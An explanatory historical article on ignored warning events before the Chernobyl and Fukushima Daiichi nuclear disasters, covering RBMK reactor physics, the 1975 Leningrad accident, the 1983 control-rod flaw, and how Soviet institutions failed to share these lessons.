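# Unheeded precursor events before the Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi disasters

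## How these reactors can fail and what counts as a precursor

The accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 are the two most severe in the history of nuclear power. In both cases engineers had seen the decisive weakness years before. In 1983, at the Ignalina plant in Soviet Lithuania, they found that the shutdown rods of a Chernobyl-type reactor could briefly raise its power. Floodwater disabled cooling-system pumps in 1999 at Blayais, on an estuary in western France, and in 2004 at the Madras plant on India's east coast. The puzzle is how these known weaknesses could still destroy reactors.

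On 26 April 1986, a power surge during a turbogenerator test destroyed Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine. Inserting the shutdown rods probably helped to make the surge destructive, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the safety advisers of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off grid power to Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the plant's emergency power and cooling equipment. The chain reactions had already stopped, but over the next few days the fuel in three reactors overheated and melted.

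The chain reaction grew out of control at Chernobyl, whereas at Fukushima it shut down as intended and the heat that remained caused the damage.

### Runaway power and the RBMK

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus in a reactor, the fission releases heat and two or three new neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The power holds steady when *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, equals 1. Reactivity, ρ = (*k* − 1)/*k*, measures the distance from that balance. The power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative.

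How fast a reactor's power rises depends on a small minority of the neutrons. Most, called prompt neutrons, appear at the instant of fission and cause the next fission within about a thousandth of a second. A share called beta (β), roughly half a per cent in a Chernobyl-type reactor, emerges seconds later from decaying fission products. While reactivity stays well below β, the chain reaction cannot grow without these late neutrons, and the control system has time to respond. Near or above 1 β, the prompt neutrons alone can sustain the growth, and power can multiply many times over within a second or so. Engineers therefore use β as a unit of reactivity.

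Operators control reactivity with rods of boron carbide, which absorbs neutrons. Pulling the rods out raises reactivity and pushing them in lowers it. In an emergency shutdown, called a scram, the rods go in as fast as the machinery allows. At Chernobyl a full insertion took 18 seconds, which is very slow compared with a surge that develops in a second or two. It took that long because each rod fitted its channel so closely that the water inside slowed it down.

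The reactor at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a Soviet design of the 1960s that also ran at Leningrad and Ignalina. Its core was a stack of graphite blocks, 7 metres high and 11.8 metres across. Vertical channels ran through the stack, and in each one water flowed past the fuel and boiled. The graphite was the moderator, which slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. According to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, a reference page from the industry's trade body, no other power reactor combines a graphite moderator with water cooling.

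In most Western reactors, water is both coolant and moderator, so boiling it away weakens the chain reaction. In an RBMK, the moderator is graphite, which stays in place when the water boils. Water also absorbs neutrons, and steam absorbs far fewer, so boiling leaves more neutrons free to cause fission. Engineers call steam bubbles "voids", and the void coefficient is the change in reactivity for a given change in the share of steam in the coolant. If it is positive, more steam raises the power, which produces still more steam.

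In the RBMK, the void coefficient went from negative to positive as the fuel aged. Calculations made after the Chernobyl accident and reported by the IAEA's advisers put it at −1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per percentage point of steam with fresh fuel and at +2.0 to +2.5 × 10⁻⁴ in a core that had reached its normal refuelling cycle. Losing all the cooling water would have lowered reactivity by about 2 β in a fresh core and raised it by 4 to 5 β in a mature one. With β near 0.005, a rise of 20 to 25 percentage points in the steam share of a mature core would have added 1 β. The designers' documentation gave the coefficient as negative in both conditions.

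In normal operation, other effects outweighed the positive void coefficient, so a quick rise in power still reduced reactivity overall. On the night of the accident they did not, partly because of the position of the control rods. The operating reactivity margin (ORM) is the equivalent number of control rods still in the core, and its lower limit at Chernobyl was 15. The operators understood the ORM as a reserve for controlling the reactor, which they needed because the core was so large that distant parts of it behaved almost like separate reactors. They did not know that the void coefficient became more positive as the ORM fell. They also could not easily check the ORM, because the equipment that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control console and needed 10 to 15 minutes for each cycle.

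Xenon poisoning pushes operators towards a low ORM. Xenon-135 is a fission product that absorbs neutrons very strongly. At steady power, neutrons destroy it about as fast as it forms. After a power reduction, iodine produced earlier keeps decaying into xenon for hours, while fewer neutrons are available to destroy it. Reactivity falls, and operators have to withdraw rods to keep the reactor running.

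In an RBMK, each control rod withdrawal made boiling more dangerous. It also meant the rod would take longer to reduce reactivity in an emergency, because the first stretch of insertion, near the edge of the core, does little. Because of the flaw found at Ignalina, fully withdrawn rods could even add reactivity at first as they were inserted, which engineers call the positive scram effect.

### Decay heat and the flood

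Fukushima's reactors were boiling water reactors of American design, which used water as the moderator and had no comparable tendency to run away. Like all power reactors, however, they needed cooling after shutdown, because fission products continue to decay and release heat after the chain reaction stops. This decay heat is about 6 or 7 per cent of full power just after shutdown and around half a per cent a day later. For a reactor producing 2,400 megawatts of heat, about the size of Fukushima's Units 2 and 3, that is roughly 150 megawatts at first and still more than 10 the next day. Ten megawatts boils off around 15 tonnes of water an hour. If nobody replaces the water, the fuel dries out and melts.

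To remove the heat, pumps circulate water past the fuel, heat exchangers transfer the heat to other circuits, and seawater pumps carry it to the sea, the plant's ultimate heat sink. The large pumps run on alternating current, normally from the grid. If the grid fails, emergency diesel generators start. Batteries power instruments, valves and controls for some hours, but they cannot drive the large pumps.

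A station blackout is "a total loss of all AC power sources" (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*), meaning both the grid and the plant's own emergency alternating current. Many reactors have a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam and can keep the reactor cooled during a blackout, usually for as long as the batteries last.

Engineers build these systems to withstand a chosen set of events, called the design basis, such as a broken pipe, an earthquake of a given strength and a maximum flood height. For many hazards, slightly exceeding the design basis does slightly more damage, but floodwater that rises just above a doorsill can fill a room that slightly lower water would have left dry. The IAEA's glossary (2022) calls this a "cliff edge effect", an abrupt change in a plant's condition after a small change in one parameter.

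Flooding can also lead to what engineers call common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several systems meant to back each other up. Suppose a diesel generator fails to start once in a hundred attempts. If diesels fail independently, two will both fail once in ten thousand attempts, and three will all fail once in a million. But if the diesels stand in neighbouring basements and the sea floods them, they fail together, however reliable each one is. The same water can reach the batteries and the switchgear, the panels that distribute power from any source, so even a restored grid connection may be of no use. Seawater pumps are exposed too, because they have to stand near the shore, and in many plants the diesels depend on them for cooling.

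The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), a US study of how industries learn from warning events, notes that a risk model may wrongly treat two failures as independent. Operating experience can reveal the error, because linked failures will occur together more often than the model predicts. A flood that stops several pumps at once is evidence of such a link, even if the plant is unharmed.

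### Precursors, near misses and forecasts

Specialists disagree on how much the word "precursor" should cover. The National Academy of Engineering deliberately chose a broad definition, "the conditions, events, and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents". A companion note for its workshop, *A Note on Definitions* (2004), limits the term to events in the accident chain. The IAEA glossary is narrower still and includes only initiating events, which are events that could start an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) also includes degraded equipment that no event has yet required to work, provided that the degradation raises the probability of core damage enough.

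In 1983, engineers at Ignalina observed a fault in the way the control rods worked, but no accident had begun, so the event would not qualify as a precursor on a literal reading of the IAEA glossary. Yet they had seen part of the later Chernobyl accident sequence when reactivity rose as the rods entered the core. A definition of a precursor that fits both disasters is an event that contains part of the sequence of a later or possible severe accident but stops short of it. The National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) puts this more plainly as "some, but not all, of the ingredients of a more undesirable situation".

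A near miss is a sequence of events that would have ended in an accident if one more thing had gone wrong. A near miss that follows the same path as the later disaster is a severe precursor. If it follows a different path, it may reveal a lot about how carefully people run a plant, but it does not expose the specific weakness behind the later disaster.

It can be hard to decide whether an accident counts as a precursor. In 1982 fuel failed in Unit 1 at Chernobyl, and the IAEA advisers count this among the accidents that had already shown major weaknesses in RBMKs. The accident damaged fuel but did not involve a runaway in the core. But the advisers also thought a ruptured fuel channel could have set off a runaway under the conditions of 1986. It is best to treat the 1982 accident as a warning about the RBMK in general and a doubtful precursor of the explosion.

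A forecast differs from a precursor because it concerns a hazard that has not yet struck. People can argue for years about the assumptions behind a calculation that a tsunami could overtop a sea wall. When water has already flooded a pump room and stopped the pumps, there is less to dispute, though people can still question whether the same could happen elsewhere, with higher water and worse luck. Before 2011, Japan had both its own forecasts and precursors from abroad, and the two kinds of warning called for different responses.

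The National Academy of Engineering points out that even a clear precursor is evidence of both danger, because something failed, and safety, because no accident followed. Reasonable people can look at the same flooded basement and conclude either that the defences nearly failed or that they worked.

### What the INES scale measures

The International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) is the usual way to rate the severity of a nuclear event. The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990, so nobody could have rated the Soviet warnings of 1975 and 1983 when they occurred. Level 0 is for events without safety significance, Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". The scale's designers intended each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below it. The *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, a table from India's nuclear regulator,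 the AERB, lists both Chernobyl and Fukushima at Level 7.

Under the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), officials score an event on its effect on people and the environment, its effect on the barriers that contain radioactive material, and the damage to "defence in depth", the successive layers of protection. The highest of the three scores becomes the rating. An event with no actual consequences is scored only on defence in depth, where the maximum is Level 3. A common-cause failure can raise the basic score by one level, but not above that maximum. A flood that knocked out all but one of a plant's cooling pumps and released nothing would therefore be rated at least four levels below Fukushima. On this scale, that means at least ten thousand times less severe, even though the failure of one more pump might have led to a comparable accident.

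A grave weakness can also score low because, for reactors at power, the defence-in-depth score depends partly on the likelihood of an event that would test the weakened protection. A flaw whose trigger everyone considers remote therefore tends to get a mild rating. The IAEA advisers report a widespread view among Soviet specialists that the conditions in which the rod flaw mattered would never arise.

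This is reasonable given the purpose of INES. The IAEA manual calls it a communication tool for the technical community, the media and the public, and warns against using it to compare the safety of plants or countries. But a low rating mainly indicates that the event did little harm, and it is a poor guide to how much engineers at other plants should worry.

### From noticing to correcting

A precursor can prevent an accident only if people notice it, analyse what it implies, share the result with everyone exposed to the same danger, and correct the fault. The National Academy of Engineering similarly says that a precursor programme must detect and prioritise events, evaluate their causes and carry out corrective action. It treats sharing information between organisations as a separate problem.

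One of its examples, from aviation, shows why. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their approach instructions near Washington, descended too early and flew into a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it, and United alerted all its pilots. But United had no established way to tell other airlines, and the TWA crew did not know about the hazard.

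A warning can go unheeded because the response stopped at any of these four steps, and the remedy depends on which one. Better instruments will not help a company that already knows about a fault and postpones the repair. In the Soviet Union, the response failed at more than one step. After the rod flaw was discovered in 1983, the chief designer informed the other RBMK plants and promised changes, but the changes never came. After an earlier accident at Leningrad in 1975, information about what had happened and why did not reach the operating staff at Chernobyl.

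## The 1975 accident at Leningrad Unit 1

The Leningrad nuclear plant is on the Gulf of Finland, about 70 kilometres from the centre of what is now St Petersburg. Its Unit 1, the first RBMK, started up in 1973, and engineers used it partly as a test bed for later reactors. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) traces the unit's early years mostly through the memoirs of people who worked there. Anatoly Aleksandrov, the project's scientific head, told the builders in 1972 that the country needed the unit running quickly so that physicists could check their calculations and correct any faults before a large building programme began. One of the first shift heads counted 2,500 technical decisions during construction and commissioning that departed from the original plans. In November 1975 the unit had an accident that Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina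 regard as the largest at a Soviet nuclear power plant before Chernobyl.

### The void coefficient in practice

Engineers began measuring the void coefficient as soon as Unit 1 started up. A new RBMK core had about 200 extra absorbers in its fuel channels to soak up the surplus neutrons from fresh fuel, and staff removed them as the fuel burned. The void coefficient of Unit 1 rose from −0.22 β with 211 of these absorbers in place to +5.1 β with 32 left. These values roughly equal the change in reactivity if all the cooling water turned to steam. They come from the 1991 report of a Soviet commission chaired by Nikolai Shteynberg, which the IAEA advisers printed with their own report.

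Tests at Chernobyl's first two units gave nearly the same results, with maximum values of +4.9 β and +5.3 β, so the drift came from the design, not from anything peculiar to the Leningrad plant. The drift also made the reactor harder to run. At about +5 β, a tilt in power from one side of the core to the other could develop in three minutes. V. Fedulenko, a physicist who later helped investigate the accident, recalled that near full power, xenon also caused a slower swing, shifting power from the top of the core to the bottom and back about once a day.

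The designers had calculated that as the water in the core turned to steam, reactivity would rise to about +2 β and then fall below zero by the time only steam was left. By this calculation, a reactor that lost all its coolant would shut itself down, so the designers did not study how to stop it in such an accident. Calculations made in 1980, 1985 and 1987 gave +5 β for the same event.

The Shteynberg commission also reports that the designers had foreseen a high positive coefficient in a mature core and accepted it to get more energy from each load of fuel. The design documentation nevertheless gave a negative value. The calculated curve may explain both, since partial boiling would add reactivity and complete boiling would remove it.

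It is unclear how much of this was documented before the accident. The Leningrad plant produced a report on the void coefficient in 1974, but the commission took the full range of values for Unit 1 from a 1977 design-institute report. Engineers in 1975 probably knew that the coefficient was becoming more positive, though perhaps not how far it would rise.

### The night of 30 November

The evidence favors 30 November 1975 as the date of the accident, though some accounts give 28 November. The Shteynberg commission, which worked from official documents, gives the later date, as do Yusov and colleagues and a chronology in Russian Life (2006).

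Five operators were in the control room that night. Mikhail Karrask, the senior reactor control engineer, was at the reactor controls. V. Abakumov, a more junior reactor engineer on the shift, later wrote the commentaries on which the historians mainly rely.

To take one of the unit's two turbines out of service for repair, the operators reduced its load to zero and brought the reactor down to half power. The turbine engineer then disconnected the wrong generator, which was still carrying its full load. Automatic protection stopped its turbine and scrammed the reactor.

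Xenon now began to build up in the core. The operators could restart the reactor at once, before there was too much xenon, or leave it shut down for a day or two until the xenon had decayed. The deputy shift head ordered them to get the disconnected generator working again as soon as possible.

By the time the operators began the restart, xenon was absorbing so many neutrons that the ORM was already below the limit then in force, which Abakumov puts at eight rods for the lowest controllable power. To get a chain reaction at all, they had to withdraw practically every manual control rod.

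Karrask succeeded at the second attempt, but only in one region of the core, around fuel channel 13-33. The rest remained poisoned by xenon. Such an imbalance grows on its own, because neutrons destroy xenon wherever the power is rising, which lets the power there rise further. With the rods out of the core, Karrask had almost no way to limit the power in the active region. As he loaded the generator, a small part of the core had to supply heat that should have come from all of it.

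A protection system detected the lopsided power and blocked any further increase. According to Abakumov, Karrask got around it by adjusting the signals from the detectors at the side of the core. Three of the investigators described the same adjustment in their memoirs, without naming anyone. They came from NIKIET, the institute that had designed the reactor, so they had some interest in blaming the operators, but their account supports Abakumov's.

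In the overloaded region, the metal cladding around the fuel began to fail on a large scale. Channel 13-33 ruptured, and contaminated water poured into the graphite and left fragments of irradiated fuel there. When a moisture alarm went off, Karrask scrammed the reactor.

Workers later removed nearly a hundred leaking fuel assemblies from the area, roughly one in seventeen of the 1,660 or so in an RBMK core. Radioactive material fell on the surrounding district, and some reached Scandinavia. The authorities told the district's population nothing. Estimates of the total release range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies, or about 5,000 to 55,000 terabecquerels. Even a firm total would be a poor measure of harm because it would combine gases that disperse within days with isotopes that settle on the ground. Yusov and colleagues judge that the effects on people and the environment were minor.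 The accident was later rated Level 3 on INES.

The participants disagreed about how close they had come to something worse. Karrask complained that he and his colleagues had been reprimanded when they deserved medals for burning only one channel and avoiding a "Sosnobyl", a pun on Chernobyl and the nearby town of Sosnovy Bor. Abakumov credited the physics of the core, arguing that the positive scram effect could not have produced enough steam in Unit 1 that night to start a runaway.

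In either case, the accident was a precursor to Chernobyl. Both the Leningrad accident and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster involved a power reduction, xenon poisoning, a restart with almost all the rods withdrawn and a badly uneven core, but the power surge at Leningrad stayed local.

### The official cause and the 1976 commission

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the Leningrad plant, investigated the accident and officially found that channel 13-33 had failed because of a manufacturing defect. The plant's director, its chief engineer, the heads of the design institutes and the operators on shift received reprimands. The ministry has never published the investigators' conclusions, and the specialist literature contains only differing paraphrases of their recommendations.

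The ministry's specialists acted as if the problem went beyond a faulty tube. In May 1976, the ministry set up a commission to revise the basic safety provisions for the RBMK. The resolution that created the commission treated cooling the fuel after a loss of water as an unsolved problem, partly because the extra steam would add reactivity. The emergency rods therefore had to act fast enough to overcome that gain and stop the chain reaction. The Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the reactor's physics, wanted an additional shutdown system that responded faster.

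Ten years before Chernobyl, the commission rightly asked NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute to check whether the existing rods were adequate and to speed up their calculations and experiments on a sharp rise in steam. The Shteynberg commission found that nobody had carried the recommendations through, and in 1986 a full insertion of the rods still took 18 seconds. Technical difficulty hardly explains the inaction, since engineers developed a system after Chernobyl that drove 24 extra rods into the core in under 2.5 seconds, and they tested it at full scale in 1987 and 1988.

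The analysis was harder than the construction because physicists needed three-dimensional computer models to calculate how steam, heat and neutrons would interact in different parts of so large a core. Soviet institutes had no such models until shortly before the Chernobyl accident. In 1976 the designers could know that the void effect was dangerous, but they could not predict exactly what it would do. This makes their failure to predict the explosion easier to understand, but it is less of an excuse for the delay over a faster shutdown system, which the Kurchatov Institute was recommending based on what it already knew.

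### What changed and what did not

The authorities made substantial changes. In 1976 they decided to raise the enrichment of RBMK fuel (its share of fissile uranium-235) from 1.8 to 2 per cent. Richer fuel can sustain a chain reaction with more absorbers in the core, and the absorbers make the void coefficient less positive. The authorities also introduced local automatic control, which uses detectors inside the core to adjust the power region by region. The newer reactors had 211 control rods, compared with 179 in the first.

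Two of these changes returned the RBMK's fuel enrichment and number of rods to roughly the levels in its 1965 draft design, which were 2 per cent and 212. The final design had reduced both. The draft also reserved 68 rods for emergency shutdown and gave the control rods absorbing sections as long as the core was high, but these features were not restored. The newer reactors had 24 emergency rods, and most of their control rods had 5-metre absorbing sections in a 7-metre core.

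The richer fuel solved the problem only temporarily, because the void coefficient again approached +5 β as the fuel burned, even with an ORM of 26 to 30 rods. The fuel in Chernobyl Unit 4 had reached a similar age by April 1986.

Local automatic control was a direct response to what had happened around channel 13-33, and it might have caught the imbalance as Karrask increased the load. But it worked only above 10 per cent of full power. A restart with a poisoned core begins below that level, where operators relied on detectors outside the core that could not measure how power was distributed within it. The designers did not calculate the void coefficient below half power, and they set no minimum power for running the reactor.

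### A limit without its full reason

The accident also led to the 15-rod limit on the ORM. Anatoly Dyatlov, deputy chief engineer at Chernobyl in 1986, wrote in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that two restrictions were added to the regulations after the Leningrad accident. The plant needed its chief engineer's permission to continue operating if the ORM fell below 26 rods, and the operators had to shut the reactor down if it fell below 15. Staff at the RBMK plants thought both limits concerned power distribution, because the reactor's documentation contained no warning that a low ORM could also undermine the emergency shutdown.

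The staff's understanding was correct but incomplete. At Leningrad, Karrask had too few control rods in the core to even out the power, and the fuel in one region overheated.

The people who wrote the limit may not have known about the ORM's effect on the void coefficient either. In a 1980 study of Chernobyl's reactors, however, NIKIET listed the factors that most affected their safety. One was that a lower ORM moved almost all the reactivity coefficients in the positive direction. Another was that, at low power, output in one part of the core could be more than ten times the average, which is close to what happened that night at Leningrad. Chernobyl's 1984 operating procedures still treated the ORM purely as a means of controlling the power distribution.

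The procedures also omitted the ORM from the list of important parameters that operators had to control at every power level, and the chapter on planned shutdowns did not require them to monitor it. Design documents for a later group of reactors at Chernobyl set the absolute minimum ORM at 10 rods instead of 15, and allowed operation below the normal minimum for up to three days if the chief engineer agreed. No alarm or automatic system was triggered when the ORM was too low.

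Under these conditions, operators could easily see the limit as one consideration to weigh against the need to produce electricity, as the shift at Leningrad had done with the earlier eight-rod limit. The designers could have explained the danger with little effort, but they would have had to admit that their reactor depended on its operators for protection that should have been automatic.

### Two ministries

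The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, whose name was meant to hide its purpose, also ran the Soviet nuclear weapons programme. A 1966 government decree made it responsible for the RBMK's design and fuel, while the Ministry of Power was to build and operate the plants. The decree also assigned the operation of Leningrad to the Ministry of Power, but by 1975 the plant belonged to Medium Machine Building. Chernobyl and Kursk, where the next RBMKs were nearing completion, belonged to the Ministry of Power.

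The accident happened at a plant run by the secretive Ministry of Medium Machine Building, but the people who most needed to learn from it worked for the Ministry of Power. Medium Machine Building treated the investigation as an internal matter. According to sources that Yusov and colleagues cite, it did not let Ministry of Power representatives take part or even read the material.

Vitaly Borets, an engineer from Chernobyl, was training at Leningrad at the time. He went to the control room the day after the accident and asked to read the shift log. The staff refused because the director had forbidden them to share such information with employees of the Ministry of Power. Others at Chernobyl eventually learned of the accident too, but neither they nor Borets could find out how it had happened.

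The state committee that supervised nuclear safety also belonged to Medium Machine Building until 1984, so one ministry contained the reactor's designers, the operators of the damaged unit, the investigators and the safety inspectors. A strong regulator might have shared the findings outside the ministry. Specialists there noticed the danger and had begun to analyse it by May 1976, but they passed on the limit on the operational reactivity margin (ORM) without explaining the reasons for it, and they did not make the reactor's slow shutdown any faster.

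The accident also remained secret abroad. On 30 April 1986, four days after the Chernobyl explosion, the Los Angeles Times' *A Chronology* listed the world's major nuclear mishaps since 1952. It omitted Leningrad, listing nothing between the March 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

On 1 December 1975, the day after the accident, the Soviet government approved the technical design for Chernobyl's second pair of reactors, Units 3 and 4. The timing is probably weak evidence of how officials weighed the accident, because the planning committees had sent the papers to the Council of Ministers in September and Medium Machine Building had not yet appointed its investigators. The next eight years matter more, because Unit 4 did not enter service until December 1983, which left plenty of time to reconsider the design. The Shteynberg commission found that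 the designers never revised the RBMK's original technical design for any later unit.

### Operators or design

Abakumov blames the accident on people who broke the rules. He argues that other engineers had taken the same reactor through low power many times without damaging it, and that no serious accident would have happened if the shift had obeyed the regulations. Karrask raised the power too quickly and defeated the system that acted to stop him. Paradoxically, Abakumov adds, Karrask's skill caused the accident, because a less able operator could not have restarted such a heavily poisoned reactor.

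This account deserves weight because Abakumov was there and the investigators confirmed the trick with the detectors. But he was also a member of the shift, and he blames two of his colleagues. He published some of his comments in 2024 under Karrask's obituary, so Karrask could not respond to them.

His evidence also suggests that the two men were not the only ones at fault. He writes that such breaches were common at Leningrad, where the chief engineer, under pressure from his superiors, put the electricity plan first. Even a two-hour stoppage could reduce output by more than a million kilowatt-hours, and the operators feared losing their bonuses. The designers should have expected operators to break the rules if doing so was normal.

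The Shteynberg commission attributed the accident to the reactor's design. It acknowledged that the operators had run with an ORM well below 15 rods, although that limit did not yet exist. It concluded from the 1976 resolution that the ministry's specialists had blamed the design and not the staff. The passages it cites support this conclusion less strongly than the commission suggests, because they concern a loss of cooling water, not a restart in a poisoned core. They show that the specialists were worried about the void effect after the accident, but they don't establish what the specialists believed had ruptured channel 13-33.

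The commission's case is stronger on the regulations. Soviet nuclear safety rules of 1974 called for reactors in which a rise in power would not itself add reactivity under any operating conditions. If designers could not achieve this, they had to prove that the reactor was safe anyway, which the RBMK's designers never did.

A second group of Soviet experts, including the directors of NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute, took a milder view in 1991. They mentioned two incidents in which fuel channels had been almost totally destroyed, one of them involving a local tilt in power, and referred to "procedural breaches". They stressed that the neighbouring channels had survived. Their survival was somewhat reassuring about the strength of the channels, but it had no bearing on whether a similar surge could spread through the whole core.

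The two explanations are compatible. The operators' decisions explain why the accident happened that night, and the design explains why a hurried restart could destroy fuel. The design mattered more for other plants, because Chernobyl would have different operators but the same type of reactor and the same pressure to meet the plan. The official finding of a manufacturing defect left out both causes and gave staff at plants with sound fuel channels no reason to think the accident concerned them.

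## The control rod flaw found in 1983 and the explosion of 1986

On 9 September 1982, less than seven years after the Leningrad accident, one of the 1,640 loaded fuel channels in Chernobyl's Unit 1 ruptured. Operators were test-running the unit near the end of a planned overhaul and were raising the power to 20 per cent. The hanger that held the channel's fuel snapped, and water wetted part of the graphite. These details come from *Report of KGB's Governance about the Emergency Stop of Chernobyl Nuclear Power* (Vakulenko, 1982), an urgent secret message to Moscow from the head of the KGB in Kyiv and the surrounding region.

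Vakulenko wrote a day after the rupture, when nobody yet knew its cause. He reported that the staff had shut the reactor down, found the cracked channel and expected to replace it within five days. He added that the accident had not heavily contaminated the plant's rooms.

Radiation did escape, however. In April 2021 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, published KGB files and said that Soviet authorities had covered up a release from the plant in 1982. One KGB report mentioned measures "to prevent panic and provocative rumors", according to the news site Rappler (2021). *Secret KGB documents on Chornobyl disaster made public*, a summary by the campaign group Promote Ukraine, calls the release "significant". Neither source gives a figure, so it is hard to tell whether Vakulenko was wrong or was only describing the inside of the building.

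The rupture was relevant to one part of the later explosion, because an RBMK's vents could handle the steam from at most two channels bursting at once. If more burst, the pressure could lift the 2,000-tonne cover plate above the core and tear the remaining channels apart, as happened in 1986. One of the two destroyed channels that the second group of Soviet experts mentioned had lost its cooling. That channel was probably at Unit 1, although the experts did not name the plant.

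But the operators shut Unit 1 down without reported difficulty, and nothing known about the rupture pointed to the control rods. A thorough inquiry would have taught engineers more about cooling and steam relief than about the shutdown system.

The KGB had kept a file on the Chernobyl plant since October 1972, according to *Chornobylske dosye KGB vid budivnyctva do avariyi*, the Ukrainian Institute of National Remembrance's collection of the files. On 20 May 1983 Colonel A. I. Samoilov of the Moscow KGB reviewed weaknesses in Soviet plant designs. He concluded that the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants, which all ran RBMKs, were extremely dangerous, according to the Digital Archive's *Chernobyl Nuclear Accident, 1986*, a collection of declassified papers.

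These warnings had little chance of reaching engineers. The KGB sent its findings on construction flaws to the Communist Party, not to the ministry or specialists, according to *Purely Soviet (self-)destruction* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian news outlet LB.ua. After the disaster, the KGB's chairman also criticised local officers for failing to tell headquarters about problems at the plant, according to a summary in the Wilson Center's *28 Newly Translated Documents on Chernobyl, 1973-1991*. Six months after Samoilov's paper, engineers measured a much more specific fault.

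### How a shutdown rod could add reactivity

When an operator pulls an absorbing rod out of its channel, water fills the space. Water also absorbs neutrons, which limits the rise in reactivity. To give the rods more effect, the RBMK's designers hung a length of graphite, called a displacer, below the absorber to keep the water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so replacing the absorber with graphite changed reactivity more than replacing it with water.

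The displacer was about 4.5 metres long, in a core 7 metres high. With the rod fully withdrawn, the displacer sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below. The absorber hung just above the core. The table shows one channel as the rod descends by 1.25 metres.

| Part of the core | Rod fully withdrawn | Rod 1.25 m lower |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1.25 m | Water | Absorber |
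| Next 1.25 m | Graphite | Water |
| Next 3.25 m | Graphite | Graphite |
| Bottom 1.25 m | Water | Graphite |

In the upper part of the core, both changes increase absorption and lower reactivity. At the bottom, graphite pushes out water and reactivity rises. The overall result depends on where the neutrons are, because a change in absorption matters most where many neutrons pass. In the simplest approximation, its effect is proportional to the square of the local neutron flux, φ:

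Δρ ≈ −A × φ²(top) + G × φ²(bottom)

Here A and G are the strengths of the changes at the top and the bottom. If, for illustration, A is four times G, the descending rod adds reactivity whenever the flux at the bottom is more than twice the flux at the top. Once the rod has travelled 1.25 metres, it has displaced all the water at the bottom, and further insertion lowers reactivity.

This approximation breaks down in the RBMK's large, loosely linked core. According to data cited by the Shteynberg commission, a layer of the core only 0.7 to 2 metres high could sustain a chain reaction by itself in some conditions. Power at the bottom of the core could then rise uncontrollably while the absorbers were still entering at the top.

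### The tests of 1983

Engineers measured the effect in November and December 1983, while commissioning Unit 1 at Ignalina and Unit 4 at Chernobyl, the reactor that later exploded. Before a new reactor produces electricity, its engineers start a chain reaction at very low power and move the rods to measure how much reactivity each one controls.

At Ignalina, manual control rods leaving their top position added up to 0.01 β of reactivity during the first 1.5 metres of travel. Four automatic control rods added up to 0.03 β over 2.5 metres. Their joint was shorter, so all the water in the channel lay below the displacer. Lowering the 24 emergency rods also added 0.03 β at first. When the engineers dropped all the rods together, including some that were already partly inserted, they saw no increase in reactivity.

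Each of these figures is far below the 1 β at which a reactor becomes uncontrollable, but an RBMK had about 200 rods. If 150 rods each added 0.01 β, the total would be 1.5 β. If each added the average for the 24 emergency rods, the total would be only about 0.2 β. These sums are crude, because the rods influence one another and the result depends on the shape of the flux, but they show that the individual measurements could not rule out a dangerous total.

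The results come from a letter of 2 February 1984, which the website Forgotten Chernobyl published in a volunteer's translation. The letter is on the letterhead of NIKIET, which was responsible for the rods as the RBMK's chief designer, and is signed by the institute's deputy head, Y. M. Cherkashov. The site's introduction wrongly credits it to Ignalina's operators.

### "A known phenomenon"

Cherkashov wrote, with some justification, that this was "a known phenomenon". Engineers had already seen slightly smaller effects when they calibrated individual rods at Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4. In February 1977 NIKIET had proposed a partial remedy, in which a scram would also insert shortened absorber rods into the bottom of the core. Most RBMKs, including Chernobyl Unit 4, never received it.

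He considered the effect harmless in practice. He argued that a rod added reactivity only if it started from the very top and the neutron flux was higher towards the bottom of the core. In normal operation up to a few dozen rods were partly inserted, and during a scram these would start absorbing neutrons at once and outweigh the reactivity added by the others.

The test in which all the rods fell together supported Cherkashov, but engineers had carried it out on new reactors with fresh fuel. It was weak evidence for how an older core would behave when it was full of xenon and nearly every rod was at the top. Cherkashov did not spell out that his reassurance depended on operators keeping enough rods partly inserted, and that a low ORM could therefore disable the emergency shutdown.

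He did propose remedies, and some went to the root of the problem:

- Engineers could lengthen the joint between absorber and displacer, so that the displacer hung lower and left no water beneath it in the core.
- They could remove the displacers altogether and cool the channels with a thin film of water. This had been in an earlier design, but the designers had dropped it because they had not tested it enough.
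- They could reduce the height of the core to 6 metres, which would also save uranium.
- Until then, operators of the RBMK-1000, the type at Chernobyl, should fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and keep the others at least 0.5 metres inside the core. For Ignalina's larger RBMK-1500 the limit would be 130.

Cherkashov also wanted NIKIET to learn from the best operators and add guidance on the order in which to withdraw rods. Engineers had already cut the displacers off the automatic control rods at all operating units, which removed the problem from 12 of Chernobyl Unit 4's 211 rods.

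More than two years before the explosion, the letter went to the Kurchatov Institute, the directors of the Kursk, Smolensk and Ignalina plants, and Chernobyl's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, among others. The information had therefore passed between the two ministries whose separation had kept the causes of the Leningrad accident from Chernobyl's staff. Yet the operators remained unaware of the danger, and the IAEA advisers found that nobody had followed up the letter.

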